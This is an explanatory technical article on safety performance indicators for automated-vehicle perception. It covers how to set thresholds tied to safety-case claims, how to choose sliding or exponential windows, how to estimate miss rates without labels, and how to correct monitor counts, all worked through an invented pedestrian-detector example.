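# Safety performance indicators over sliding windows for monitoring machine-learning perception in service

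## What is a safety performance indicator, and why compute it over a window?

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to one statement in the argument that a system is safe. When the quantity crosses the threshold, that statement is in doubt. Engineers of automated vehicles use SPIs to monitor machine-learning perception, among other things. Perception is the software, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, that turns camera or radar data into a list of the objects around the vehicle. The measured quantity is often an error rate. A single image has no error rate, so engineers compute it over a stretch of recent operation, called the window.

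Safety performance indicators are needed because a detector can pass every test before release and get worse afterwards without any component reporting a fault. For example, the lens cover may slowly haze over, or a city may replace its street lamps. The camera still delivers images on time, the computer still runs the network, and the network still draws boxes around most pedestrians, so no self-test fails. If the vehicle also has a radar that detects pedestrians, it may drive no differently when the camera misses more of them, until the radar misses the same person.

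The change can also come from the people who run the system. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) describe how operators relax a safeguard a little to gain performance, see no accident, and relax another, until the system appears safe but runs at a higher risk than anyone approved. Aviation safety specialists call this practical drift. For example, operators might raise the confidence score a pedestrian detector needs before it reports a person, which reduces needless braking but makes the detector miss more people. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift from drift in the environment, such as the new street lamps, but a rising error rate can reveal either.

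### From a claim to an indicator

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It is made up of claims, each a single statement that can be true or false. Narrower claims support broader ones. In Philip Koopman's *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (2021), for example, the claim that the system avoids pedestrians depends on three others: that it detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Tests, analyses and simulations support these three claims.

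The claim about detection needs a number before anyone can check it. A false negative, or miss, is a pedestrian who is present and whom the detector does not report. A false positive is a report of a pedestrian where there is none. Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the detector finds:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

The miss rate is 1 minus recall. A detector that finds 980 of 1,000 pedestrians has a recall of 98% and a miss rate of 2%, however many false positives it produces.

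The running example is an invented camera-based pedestrian detector. It produces 10 scored frames a second, and each contains one nearby pedestrian, so each counts as a hit or a miss. The safety case includes the claim that the detector misses the pedestrian in at most 2% of frames. At some point in service, the true miss rate rises from 2% to 6%, so the average time between misses falls from 5 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

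A safety performance indicator (SPI), as Koopman defined it in 2021, compares a metric with a threshold to "condition a claim" in the safety case, and the metric must be "supported by evidence". He credited this definition largely to his colleague Aaron Kane. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, had already used the term more loosely for performance metrics related to safety, which let people apply it to almost anything they measured. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the wording of Koopman's definition from UL 4600 itself.

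The metric here is the share of scored frames that the detector misses. "Supported by evidence" means that its values are measured, in testing or in service, rather than calculated from theory. Comparing the metric with the threshold gives a true or false result, and the SPI is violated while the metric is on the wrong side of the threshold. "Condition a claim" means that the result applies to a specific claim, in this case the one about 2%.

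A miss rate of 1% is therefore not an SPI by itself. It meets the invented claim, but it would violate a safety case that needed the camera to miss no more than 0.5% because no other sensor covers the road directly ahead. If good radar backed up the camera, a miss rate of 5% might be acceptable.

Many of the things a development team measures fail this test and remain key performance indicators (KPIs), which track progress or product quality. One example is how smoothly a vehicle corners. Rough cornering may correlate with crashes, since sloppy control can cause both, but smoothness is an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it staying within a set limit.

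A runtime monitor, unlike an SPI, is software that checks individual inputs or outputs of the perception component during operation. It may slow the vehicle at once, for example because the current image is too dark to trust. An SPI concerns a claim about many images or many kilometres, and a single vehicle may have no useful response to a violation. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, only the fleet's pooled record can show whether a given incident falls within that limit. The two tools overlap. Some SPI violations also trigger a shutdown, and an SPI can count how often a runtime monitor intervenes.

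### What a violation proves, and what a pass does not

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim is false whenever its SPI is violated, but may also be false when the SPI is satisfied. Suppose the invented detector's metric covers only daytime frames, which make up 80% of the total. If the detector's miss rate is 1.5% by day and 9% at night, its overall miss rate is 3%, so the claim is false even though the SPI is satisfied.

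The second gap is that a real safety case is so large that engineers can attach SPIs to only some of its claims. As a starting point, Ratiu and colleagues propose a set of indicators about the SPIs, which they call meta-SPIs, to watch for both gaps. One fires when a system-level loss occurs although no SPI lower in the argument was violated, so it can fire only after a loss. Another fires when an SPI on a high-level claim is violated but none below it was, which may happen when the high-level event is still only a near miss.

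A violation falsifies a claim outright only if the metric measures exactly what the claim states. A rate computed from a sample only estimates the true rate, so it can exceed the threshold even when the claim is true. For example, a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 2% satisfies a claim that it misses at most 2%, yet about four in ten independent samples of 600 frames would show a rate above 2% by chance. So either the threshold must leave room for chance, or a violation is only evidence against the claim, not a refutation.

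### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn before harm happens. They count events such as near misses, traffic-rule violations, unexpected activations of a fail-safe, or objects that flicker between two classifications from frame to frame. UL 4600 states, in a note to its chapter on metrics, that relying solely on lagging indicators is not acceptable.

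Incidents are too rare to show quickly whether a fleet is within its safety budget. With a budget of one incident per 100 million km, a fleet of 100 vehicles that each cover 100,000 km a year would expect one incident in ten years. Even if the true rate were three times the budget, the first incident would take more than three years, on average. By contrast, the invented detector yields 36,000 scored frames in each hour with a pedestrian in view.

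Even with plentiful data, a leading indicator is of little use if it does not predict the harm. UL 4600 therefore recommends a loop in which developers use leading metrics to estimate the risk that remains after mitigation, compare the estimate with later lagging metrics, and recalibrate. Other clauses, as Ratiu and colleagues map them, make SPIs a mandatory part of the safety case, cover collecting violations and improving the product in response, and call for a review of the SPIs when software changes. The standard also ties SPI data to the configuration it came from. This matters for a windowed error rate because a window that spans a software update averages the errors of two different detectors.

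Aviation distinguishes leading from lagging indicators differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation standards, reserves "leading" for indicators of processes and inputs. Examples in its *Safety Management Manual* include the share of staff who complete safety training on time and the frequency of bird-scaring. ICAO classes indicators of frequent, low-severity events as lagging, and also calls them precursor indicators. A detector's miss rate would therefore be lagging under ICAO's definitions and leading under UL 4600. The two still agree in substance. ICAO warns that a year with one accident or none cannot support trend analysis and can create false confidence in an organisation that is "perilously close to an accident", and it advises combining all these kinds of indicator.

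### Aviation's alert levels

The term has a long history in aviation safety management, where its meaning is less specific. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) redefines an SPI, with effect from 26 November 2026, as a "data-based metric used to measure and monitor" the safety performance of a state or a service provider, including progress towards a safety objective. Neither this definition nor the one it replaces includes a threshold or a claim. Aviation defines targets (what the organisation wants to achieve) and triggers or alert levels (where someone must look into the matter) separately. UL 4600's definition is wider, because it includes technical and design metrics, but also stricter, because it requires a threshold and a claim.

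Analysts can set alert levels from the indicator's own past values. They calculate the mean and the standard deviation (SD, the typical distance of the values from their mean) over one period, then set alert levels for the next period at one, two and three SDs above the mean. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with four yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3 and the SD is 0.5, so the alert levels for the following year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. National authorities also prescribe this method. For example, the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Indicators* (2025) requires the same three levels for incident rates at flight schools, with a reset every year or two.

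In ICAO's worked example, the lowest line, 3.5, equals the rate in two of the four years used to calculate it, so an ordinary bad year would reach it. A volatile history also moves the lines further from the average, as ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* acknowledges. And a baseline that moves with the record can follow a slow decline in performance, whereas a threshold taken from a claim in the safety case stays fixed. Suppose the invented detector's miss rate rose by 0.3 percentage points each period while two SDs came to 0.4 points. The average for each period would stay below its two-SD line from 2% to 6%.

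Authorities differ on what crossing an alert level means. Tanzania's regulator treats the level as the boundary between the acceptable and unacceptable regions. ICAO treats a crossing only as a sign that the activity has moved beyond a preset limit, and lets decision-makers choose whether to act. ICAO also does not require a trigger for every SPI. It considers triggers best suited to purely technical systems with ample data, such as aircraft engines, and less suited to organisations of people. By that standard, a perception component is a good candidate for a trigger, provided that someone can tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

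### Why a window, and which kind

ICAO prefers rates to counts, because counts rise and fall with activity. If air traffic controllers record three altitude deviations in July and six in August, and August had twice the traffic, the count has doubled but the rate is unchanged. (ICAO describes the rate as falling in this example, but both figures double.) The denominator of the rate is the exposure, which is the amount of operation measured in frames, encounters, hours or kilometres. Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric and a threshold over a stated exposure.

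The paper's example is an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network, with a safeguard that disengages the network when its position estimate is wrong. In the invented test data, the safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. The limit is two failures in ten taxi operations, which is deliberately stricter than the test average. If operations are independent, a safeguard that performed exactly as it had in the tests would exceed that limit in about 47% of ten-operation blocks, so ten operations are too few to distinguish a safeguard that is slightly worse than required from one that had bad luck.

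A single frame gives far weaker evidence. In the running example, a miss is three times as likely at a miss rate of 6% as at 2%, so one miss triples the odds of degradation, for example from 1:1,000 to 3:1,000. A hit multiplies the odds by 0.96. Ten frames don't help much either. One miss among them puts the measured rate at 10%, five times the claimed limit, and a healthy detector will miss at least one of ten frames about 18% of the time. At the degraded rate, 54% of ten-frame stretches contain no miss.

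In one minute of scored operation, or 600 frames, the healthy detector should have about 12 misses and the degraded one about 36. If frames were independent, the healthy detector's count would typically differ from 12 by only three or four. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so misses come in runs, and the two detectors are harder to tell apart than they would be with independent frames.

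- A **sliding window** holds the most recent n frames. As each new frame arrives the oldest drops out, so the figure updates ten times a second and consecutive windows share all but one frame. With n = 600, the expected rate passes 3% fifteen seconds after the rise and reaches 6% after a minute.
- **Non-overlapping windows** cut the record into separate blocks of n frames, as a monthly incident chart does. They share no data and so are easier to analyse, but a verdict comes only at the end of each block, and a rise halfway through a block shows up there as 4%.
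- An **exponentially weighted average** never drops a frame but lets its influence fade: new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest result, where a miss counts 1 and a hit 0. With λ = 0.01 a frame's weight halves about every 69 frames, or 7 seconds.
- A **cumulative average** weighs everything since the start equally. After 100 hours at 2%, ten minutes at 6% lift it to 2.007%, a shift smaller than the chance scatter in the average itself.

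The cumulative figure summarizes the detector's performance over its life, but it is nearly useless for noticing that the detector has just got worse. The other three discount older data at a rate the engineer chooses. Discounting it faster reveals a change sooner but causes more false alarms. The number of informative events in the window matters more than the time it spans. ICAO found that even five-year moving averages of accident rates left too much random variation for analysts to spot significant changes easily.

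## What can be measured when the correct answer is unknown?

The running example assumed that every frame is already scored as a hit or a miss. This is possible in testing because people label each pedestrian with a box. Engineers call these labels the ground truth. Nobody labels the data from a vehicle in service, so an indicator needs a substitute. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) formally defines the problem as estimating the error rate that labels would have shown, given the trained detector, its training data and a stream of unlabelled data from service.

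Misses are harder to count than false positives because a miss, unlike a false positive, leaves no box to check against another source. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring laser-based detectors, calls such failures silent because the planning software gets no sign that an object is missing. The number of pedestrians present, which is the denominator of the miss rate, is also unknown in service.

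### Disagreement with another observer

Disagreement between two sensors can be measured without knowing the correct answer. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) compares the objects detected by a camera with those detected by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Its monitor checks only objects within a region of interest around the vehicle, calculated from the vehicle's speed and steering angle. It pairs camera and LiDAR objects whose class, distance, width and height agree within set limits, and counts any unpaired object as an inconsistency. An inconsistency alone does not show which sensor is wrong. If only the LiDAR reports a pedestrian, either the camera has missed someone or the LiDAR has reported someone who isn't there.

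The team tested the monitor on a 1:8 model car in three static scenes, and it returned the intended result each time. This shows that the logic works, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate. The algorithm also returns "valid" when both lists are empty, so it counts it as agreement when both sensors miss a pedestrian. The two lists were less independent than they look, since both came from the same type of neural network and both took distances from the LiDAR.

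When two sensors miss the same pedestrians, comparing the sensors can hide a large change in the miss rate. Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians pass the invented detector. The camera misses 60 of them and a radar misses 50. Engineers who use the radar as the reference can check the camera only on the 950 pedestrians that the radar found. If the sensors fail independently, about 57 of the camera's misses are in that group, which gives the correct miss rate of 6%. But if both sensors missed 40 pedestrians who were half hidden behind parked cars, only 20 of the camera's misses are in the group. The measured rate is then 2.1%, barely above the indicator's limit, even though the camera misses three times as many people as the claim allows.

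A human observer can also miss what the perception system misses. Aslam and colleagues describe a 2016 crash in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver detected a turning lorry with white sides against a bright sky.

An observer in a different position can see pedestrians whom parked cars hide from the vehicle. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, by Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, proposes that vehicles and roadside sensors exchange lists of detected objects by radio and merge them into a common picture, against which a monitor checks each vehicle's perception. Pedestrians' phones could also transmit their positions, which would provide evidence even when no one sees them. The paper presents a concept and a plan for simulations but no results, and it leaves open whether a monitor outside the vehicle could respond in time. Thick fog would still blind several observers at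 once, and vehicles that run the same perception network would tend to miss the same people.

### Flicker, instability and broken physical rules

Inconsistencies over time in a single sensor's detections can also reveal errors. Tracking software links detections of the same object from frame to frame. If the invented detector reports a pedestrian for two seconds, loses her for four frames and then detects her again, she was almost certainly there throughout, so engineers can count four misses. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method that uses such gaps, together with disagreements between the two cameras of a stereo pair. Brief changes of class also indicate errors, because a pedestrian does not turn into a bicycle and back within half a second.

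These checks miss steady errors. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, there is no track in which to find a gap. If it first reports someone at 15 metres when it should have done so at 40, the track still looks perfect. A detector that misses some pedestrians completely can therefore flicker less than one that briefly loses each of them.

Engineers can also provoke instability deliberately. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, made nine slightly altered copies of each image, with changes to brightness, contrast, blur and so on, and measured how well the detector's boxes overlapped from copy to copy. They explain the idea with a simplified case. If the detector finds a single object in each copy with probability p, independently, then two copies give the same outcome with probability

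agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement falls as the detector gets worse, from 0.96 at p = 0.98 to 0.89 at p = 0.94. But it rises again below p = 0.5, and a detector that never finds the object agrees with itself perfectly. The actual score avoids rewarding such a detector by giving zero when neither copy has any boxes. An empty road therefore also scores zero, so a window with many empty roads would look like a window with a bad detector.

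Manoharan and colleagues used the score to compare two detectors on 1,000 street images. They checked the results against F1, a standard measure that combines recall with the share of reports that are correct. The score and F1 ranked the same detector higher on 95% of the images where both measures showed a clear difference. Only 130 images met that condition, and identifying them required labels. Simpler signals did no better than chance on the same kind of test. Mean confidence agreed with F1 on 55% of the retained images, and stability in the number of detections agreed on 46%. The score helps to choose between detectors, but it does not measure the miss rate. Processing the nine copies took about 265 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, too slow to check every frame at ten frames a second.

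Physical rules are much easier to check. A pedestrian who moves 10 metres between two frames of the invented detector would be travelling at 360 km/h, and a box whose size and distance imply a person four metres tall is wrong. Almost every violation points to a real error somewhere in the system. However, *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) notes that rule-based monitors cover only the hazards that someone has specified. Few missed detections break any rule, because an empty pavement is physically plausible. The main exception is a pedestrian who vanishes in the open.

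### The detector's own uncertainty

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each box. If the scores are calibrated, 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct, so engineers can expect about ten false positives among 100 such boxes without checking any of them. Raw scores are rarely this well calibrated. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, and Rahman and colleagues add in their 2021 survey that this often happens on data unlike the training data. An indicator based on confidence is therefore least trustworthy when conditions have changed.

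In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the scores separately for each class before estimating performance, since a correction fitted mostly to common classes may not suit rare ones. Any such correction is based on old labelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume that the mix of inputs may change but a given input is still as likely as before to have a given answer. This assumption would fail if 19 in 20 of the faint upright shapes in the test images were lamp posts, but half of those in a new town were people in dark coats. The system would then miss far more people, even with the same images and scores.

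A missed pedestrian also has no box, and so no score. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) examines the many overlapping candidate boxes that a detector generates before discarding most of them. It reports that accuracy tends to be low when candidates cluster tightly around a box with low confidence, and high when the candidates around a confident box are confident too. The paper turns these two patterns into scores, averages each over a set of images, and fits a linear formula that predicts the detector's accuracy on the whole set. This method suits a sliding window because it averages over many images. But the formula's weights come from artificially corrupted images, and the scores still don't reflect pedestrians for whom the detector generated no candidate box.

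Engineers can measure the statistical distance between current and training images without using the model's outputs. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are safe and some familiar ones are dangerous.

### A second model that predicts failure

Another option is to run the detector on labelled video, record where it fails, and train a second network to recognise those situations. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) did this for single frames. It predicted mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or places boxes badly. The score can jump between two nearly identical frames, which causes false alarms. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*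 (2020), by the same researchers, therefore used a sliding window of ten frames.

One study trained an object detector on one driving dataset and ran it on a second to record its internal signals and mean average precision (mAP). It then trained a monitor on those records and tested it on a third dataset. With a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of good windows, the monitor caught between 87% and 95% of the windows in which mAP was below 0.4. A simpler monitor that used only the confidence, size and overlap of the boxes caught 8% to 21%. Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. In one setting the monitor caught 95% of bad windows while flagging 6.4% of good ones, which implies an area under the trade-off curve of at least 0.889, but the paper gives 0.873. The monitor also does not directly test the claim in the running example. Because mAP mixes misses with other errors, and 0.4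 is a very low score, a rise in misses from 2% to 6% may not trigger the alarm.

Later work predicts misses more directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains its monitor to predict missed people, and criticises earlier predictors for relying only on signals from inside the detector. If those signals contain no trace of a pedestrian, a monitor that reads only them has no evidence of the miss. *TRIM* does use internal signals, but follows them over successive frames to predict objects that the detector is missing or is about to miss. Cheng and colleagues address the monitor's own errors by searching a simulator for situations like those in which it failed and retraining it on them. Their monitor predicts collisions, though, so it would not give a miss rate for the camera.

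All these monitors depend on examples of failure, which are scarce when the detector is good. Researchers at the University of York and the University of Oxford manufactured them. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, started with 4,110 small images of German speed-limit signs, on which an existing classifier was 98% accurate. They applied blur and haze at five levels each, including none, which made 25 versions of the dataset and 102,750 images. For haze, they mixed each pixel with a fixed colour:

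new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

where ε, the strength of the haze, went up to 0.8.

They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version. They labelled the 15 versions with at least 70% accuracy as safe for normal driving. The seven versions with accuracy between 40% and 70% required a lower top speed, and the three below 40% required an end to automated driving. They trained a second network to assign single images to these three groups, and it classified 92% of the test images correctly.

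That figure is less impressive than it sounds because always answering "normal" would be right 60% of the time, and the test images had the same kinds and levels of degradation as the training images. Each label also applies to a whole version of the dataset, so within a version, the images that the classifier got right have the same label as those it got wrong. The network therefore detects bad viewing conditions rather than individual errors. It might detect haze on a lens cover but has no training on new street lamps. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real degradation is more complex. They also warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that gives too many false warnings, and suggest issuing a warning only after several high-risk inputs.

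Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, wanted a monitor whose reasons people could read. They ran a publicly available object detector on street images and recorded whether it missed anything in each one. They then described each image by its weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. From 6,127 images, their algorithm formed ten groups of similar conditions, each with a rule that predicts whether the detector will make an error. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a group to varying degrees. The rules predicted errors for two groups, which covered city streets on certain dark, clear nights and on certain overcast days. The team excluded both groups from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate.

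The fuzzy monitor was tested on the images within this domain from a further 2,626. It caught an error on 1.75% of them and missed one on 39.7%. It flagged about 4% of the images with an error and 2.5% of those without. A monitor that answered at random caught errors on 20% of the images but needlessly flagged 24%. This comparison is rough, because the errors caught and missed should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%. The fuzzy monitor caught no hazardous errors, meaning missed cars in the vehicle's path, though its test included only about 11. A neural network caught most of the hazardous errors but needlessly flagged 77% of the images.

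Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety, and say its gain was small because the worst conditions had been excluded beforehand. But the detector still missed something in about 41% of the remaining images, so the monitor had many failures left to catch. A more likely reason for the small gain is that weather and brightness are poor indicators of whether a particular car is small or half hidden. The rules may still help engineers describe where a detector works well, but a count of their flags would be almost useless for estimating its miss rate.

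### Labels that arrive late

If an indicator covers days or weeks, engineers have time to reprocess each trip's recordings with a larger network, which can give better answers because it has no time limit and can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If the detector first reported a pedestrian at 15 metres, the software can follow her backwards through the recording and count the earlier frames in which she was visible but unreported. This reveals late detections that a check for flicker misses, but not people whom neither network ever detects.

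Human reviewers can label a random sample of frames to estimate the miss rate. With 600 independent frames and a true miss rate of 2%, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell 2% from 6% but not from 2.5%. Misses are more common among frames that a monitor has flagged, but reviewing only those frames underestimates the miss rate. Suppose that 10,000 frames contain 200 misses, and the monitor flags 160 of them along with 196 hits. Reviewers who see only the 356 flagged frames would find 160 misses and estimate a miss rate of 1.6% across all 10,000 frames. The other 40 misses are spread over 9,644 unflagged frames, about one in 240, so the review must also include a large random sample of unflagged frames.

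Even human labels depend on what the camera captured. If a pedestrian in dark clothes is not visible in the image, both the detector and the reviewers will miss that person. Recordings from other sensors or viewpoints help, as long as they did not fail at the same moment.

### Correcting the count for monitor errors

Delayed labels are most valuable for measuring how often a monitor is wrong, because engineers can then correct its count. Two numbers describe the monitor. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of the detector's misses that it flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of hits that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the detector's true miss rate is p, the monitor flags a share q of the frames:

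q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the share of frames flagged for real misses, and the second is the share flagged falsely. Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, as in the example of 10,000 frames. At a true miss rate of 2%, real misses contribute 1.6% and false flags 1.96%, so the monitor flags 3.56% of frames. At 6%, the two parts are 4.8% and 1.88%, and the total is 6.68%. The flagged rate less than doubles when the miss rate triples, because the share of false flags hardly changes. Comparing the flagged rate directly with the claimed 2% would also be a mistake, because the monitor would flag 2% of frames even if the detector missed nothing.

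Solving the equation for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

A flagged rate of 6.68% gives (0.0668 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.06, as it should.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. In a window of 600 independent frames, chance alone shifts a directly measured miss rate of 2% by about 0.6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate by about 1.0. The corrected estimate can even be negative, as when nine flagged frames out of 600 give −0.6%. The noise increases as the divisor, Se + Sp − 1, approaches zero. For the fuzzy monitor the divisor is about 0.02, so the correction would magnify chance variation in the flagged rate more than fiftyfold.

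Engineers need to measure specificity particularly carefully because hits far outnumber misses. If the true specificity is 0.97 and they assume 0.98, they will estimate a 2% miss rate as 3.3%. An error of the same size in sensitivity changes the estimate by less than 0.03 percentage points. Removing either error requires more labelled frames, not just more frames collected in service.

Both numbers can also change with the conditions, which makes the correction misleading. The table shows what happens when engineers keep using 0.80 and 0.98 even when the actual values differ.

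| Situation | True miss rate | Actual Se | Actual Sp | Flagged rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 2% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 3.56% | 2.0% |
| Detector degrades | 6% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 6.68% | 6.0% |
| Monitor gives more false flags | 2% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.50% | 5.8% |
| Detector degrades and monitor misses the same people | 6% | 0.28 | 0.98 | 3.56% | 2.0% |

If rain on the radar creates false reports of pedestrians, specificity falls and a healthy camera appears to have degraded. This false alarm wastes time and reduces trust, but people will investigate it. The last row shows a more dangerous case, in which whatever makes the detector worse also hides the pedestrians from the monitor. Sensitivity then falls just as misses rise, and the flagged rate may not change. The parked cars had this effect, and the radar exposed only 20 of the camera's 60 misses, a sensitivity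 of 0.33.

Engineers can reduce the problem by measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for day, night, rain and other conditions, correcting each condition's count with its own values, and weighting the results by exposure. This works only for conditions they have already labelled. For new conditions, they can report a range. If specificity stays at 0.98 but sensitivity could be from 0.30 to 0.80, a flagged rate of 3.56% fits any true miss rate from 2.0% to 5.6%, so engineers cannot tell from the indicator whether the claim of at most 2% still holds.

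## How are single frames combined into one figure?

After marking each frame as a hit or a miss, engineers must choose what to divide the number of misses by. Depending on that choice, two teams with the same recordings and labels can report miss rates of 20% and 100% for the same five seconds of driving.

### What counts as one observation

The running example avoids this problem because each scored frame contains exactly one nearby pedestrian. On real streets, the number varies. Suppose a vehicle approaches a crossing for five seconds, or 50 frames, and three people appear. A woman waits at the kerb in all 50 frames, and the detector misses her in ten of the first 40. A man crosses during the first 40 frames, and the detector finds him in every one. A child steps out from behind a parked van and is visible for the last ten frames, but the detector never finds her. The tracking software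 drops a person after nine missed frames in a row.

| Unit | What counts as a failure | Woman's ten misses scattered | Woman's ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a frame | Detector does not report this person | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Frame | Detector misses at least one person | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Object (one person) | Detector never reports this person | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
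| Track | Track breaks or never starts | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Encounter | Detector never reports at least one person | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

All these figures are correct, but a claim of "at most 2%" means something different for each. Rates per frame also give more weight to encounters that last longer. A vehicle stuck in traffic beside a bus stop can collect 600 easy frames of one person in a minute, while a fast approach to a child at the roadside may yield only 20. A rate per encounter weighs the two equally, but it needs a definition of failure that fits the hazard, such as not detecting the person before the vehicle has to brake.

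The claim must also specify which pedestrians count. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case for an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. It allows a false negative rate of up to 7% within 50 metres. The rate covers only people on or near the road whom the vehicle would reach in under four seconds and whom the radar has already detected. Its denominator therefore excludes anyone the radar misses.

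*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) shows how much the choice of objects can matter. In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects, a recall of 56%, with no false positives. The paper's own safety score for the scene is zero, because the missed objects included a cyclist whom the vehicle might have hit, and such a collision would probably be fatal.

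False positives need a different denominator from misses, because nobody can count the places where the detector correctly reported nothing. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) therefore divides misses by the number of labelled pedestrians, and "ghost detections", a particularly disruptive kind of false positive, by the number of images.

Averaging miss rates across a fleet can also mislead, because a vehicle with little data can dominate the result. If one vehicle misses 1 of 10 pedestrians and another misses 10 of 990, the average of their rates is 5.5%, but together they miss only 1.1% of the pedestrians. Adding up the counts before dividing prevents this distortion.

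### Scattered misses and runs of misses

The miss rate for the woman at the kerb is 20% whether the ten misses are scattered or consecutive. If they are scattered, the tracking software fills each gap from the frames around it, and the vehicle may behave as if it had detected her in every frame. If they are consecutive, they last a full second, in which the software loses track of her and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

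In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested this difference in a simulator. Their automated vehicle followed another vehicle to a red light while software deleted the lead vehicle from some frames. They varied the share of frames with a detection and the length of the gaps between detections, and ran each setting at least 30 times. Detecting the lead vehicle in more frames prevented more collisions, but only up to about 75% of frames. Gap length mattered much more, and the automated vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

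Short interruptions can still be harmful. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the vehicle's path, and the software detected him in every frame but often failed to recognise him as the same person. It could not work out his speed, did not predict that he would step in front of the vehicle, and did not brake.

Engineers can calculate how long a run of missed frames must be to be dangerous. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, did this for a vehicle approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, with ten frames a second. Their tracker lost a car after nine consecutive misses. From physics and simulation, they calculated that a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or five more frames, could then cause a crash. A hazardous sequence therefore needs at least 14 misses, though 14 are not always enough, because the tracker can compensate for separate groups of misses. Salvi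 and colleagues reused both numbers for their fuzzy monitor, but counted even a single missed frame as hazardous if the car was in the vehicle's path.

A "k misses in n frames" rule counts the misses in a short run of frames. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, require that the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one of five frames, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five frames last a sixth of a second. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adapts the rule to ten images a second, where five frames last half a second, and requires 99% of five-frame sequences to meet it. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) bases its window on the time it assumes a vehicle has to react to a persistent error, about half a second. That is 15 frames at 30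 a second, and an error counts as persistent if it appears in ten of them.

Such rules are more sensitive to degradation than a plain miss rate is. If misses are independent, a detector with a miss rate of 2% breaks the one-in-five rule in 0.4% of five-frame sequences, and one with a miss rate of 6% breaks it in 3.2%. Tripling the miss rate therefore raises the share of failed sequences eightfold. The rule is also sensitive to clustering. If the detector misses each person either in all five frames or in none, a miss rate of 2% breaks the rule in 2% of sequences, five times as many as when the misses are independent.

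### Windows with nothing to detect

In a quiet suburb at night, a vehicle may drive for an hour without encountering a pedestrian. The detector's miss rate is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Software that stores this as 0% makes the detector look perfect. Dividing by all frames also makes the detector look better than it is. If 30 of the 600 frames in a window contain a pedestrian and the detector misses the pedestrian in three of them, its miss rate is 10%, but the misses make up only 0.5% of all frames.

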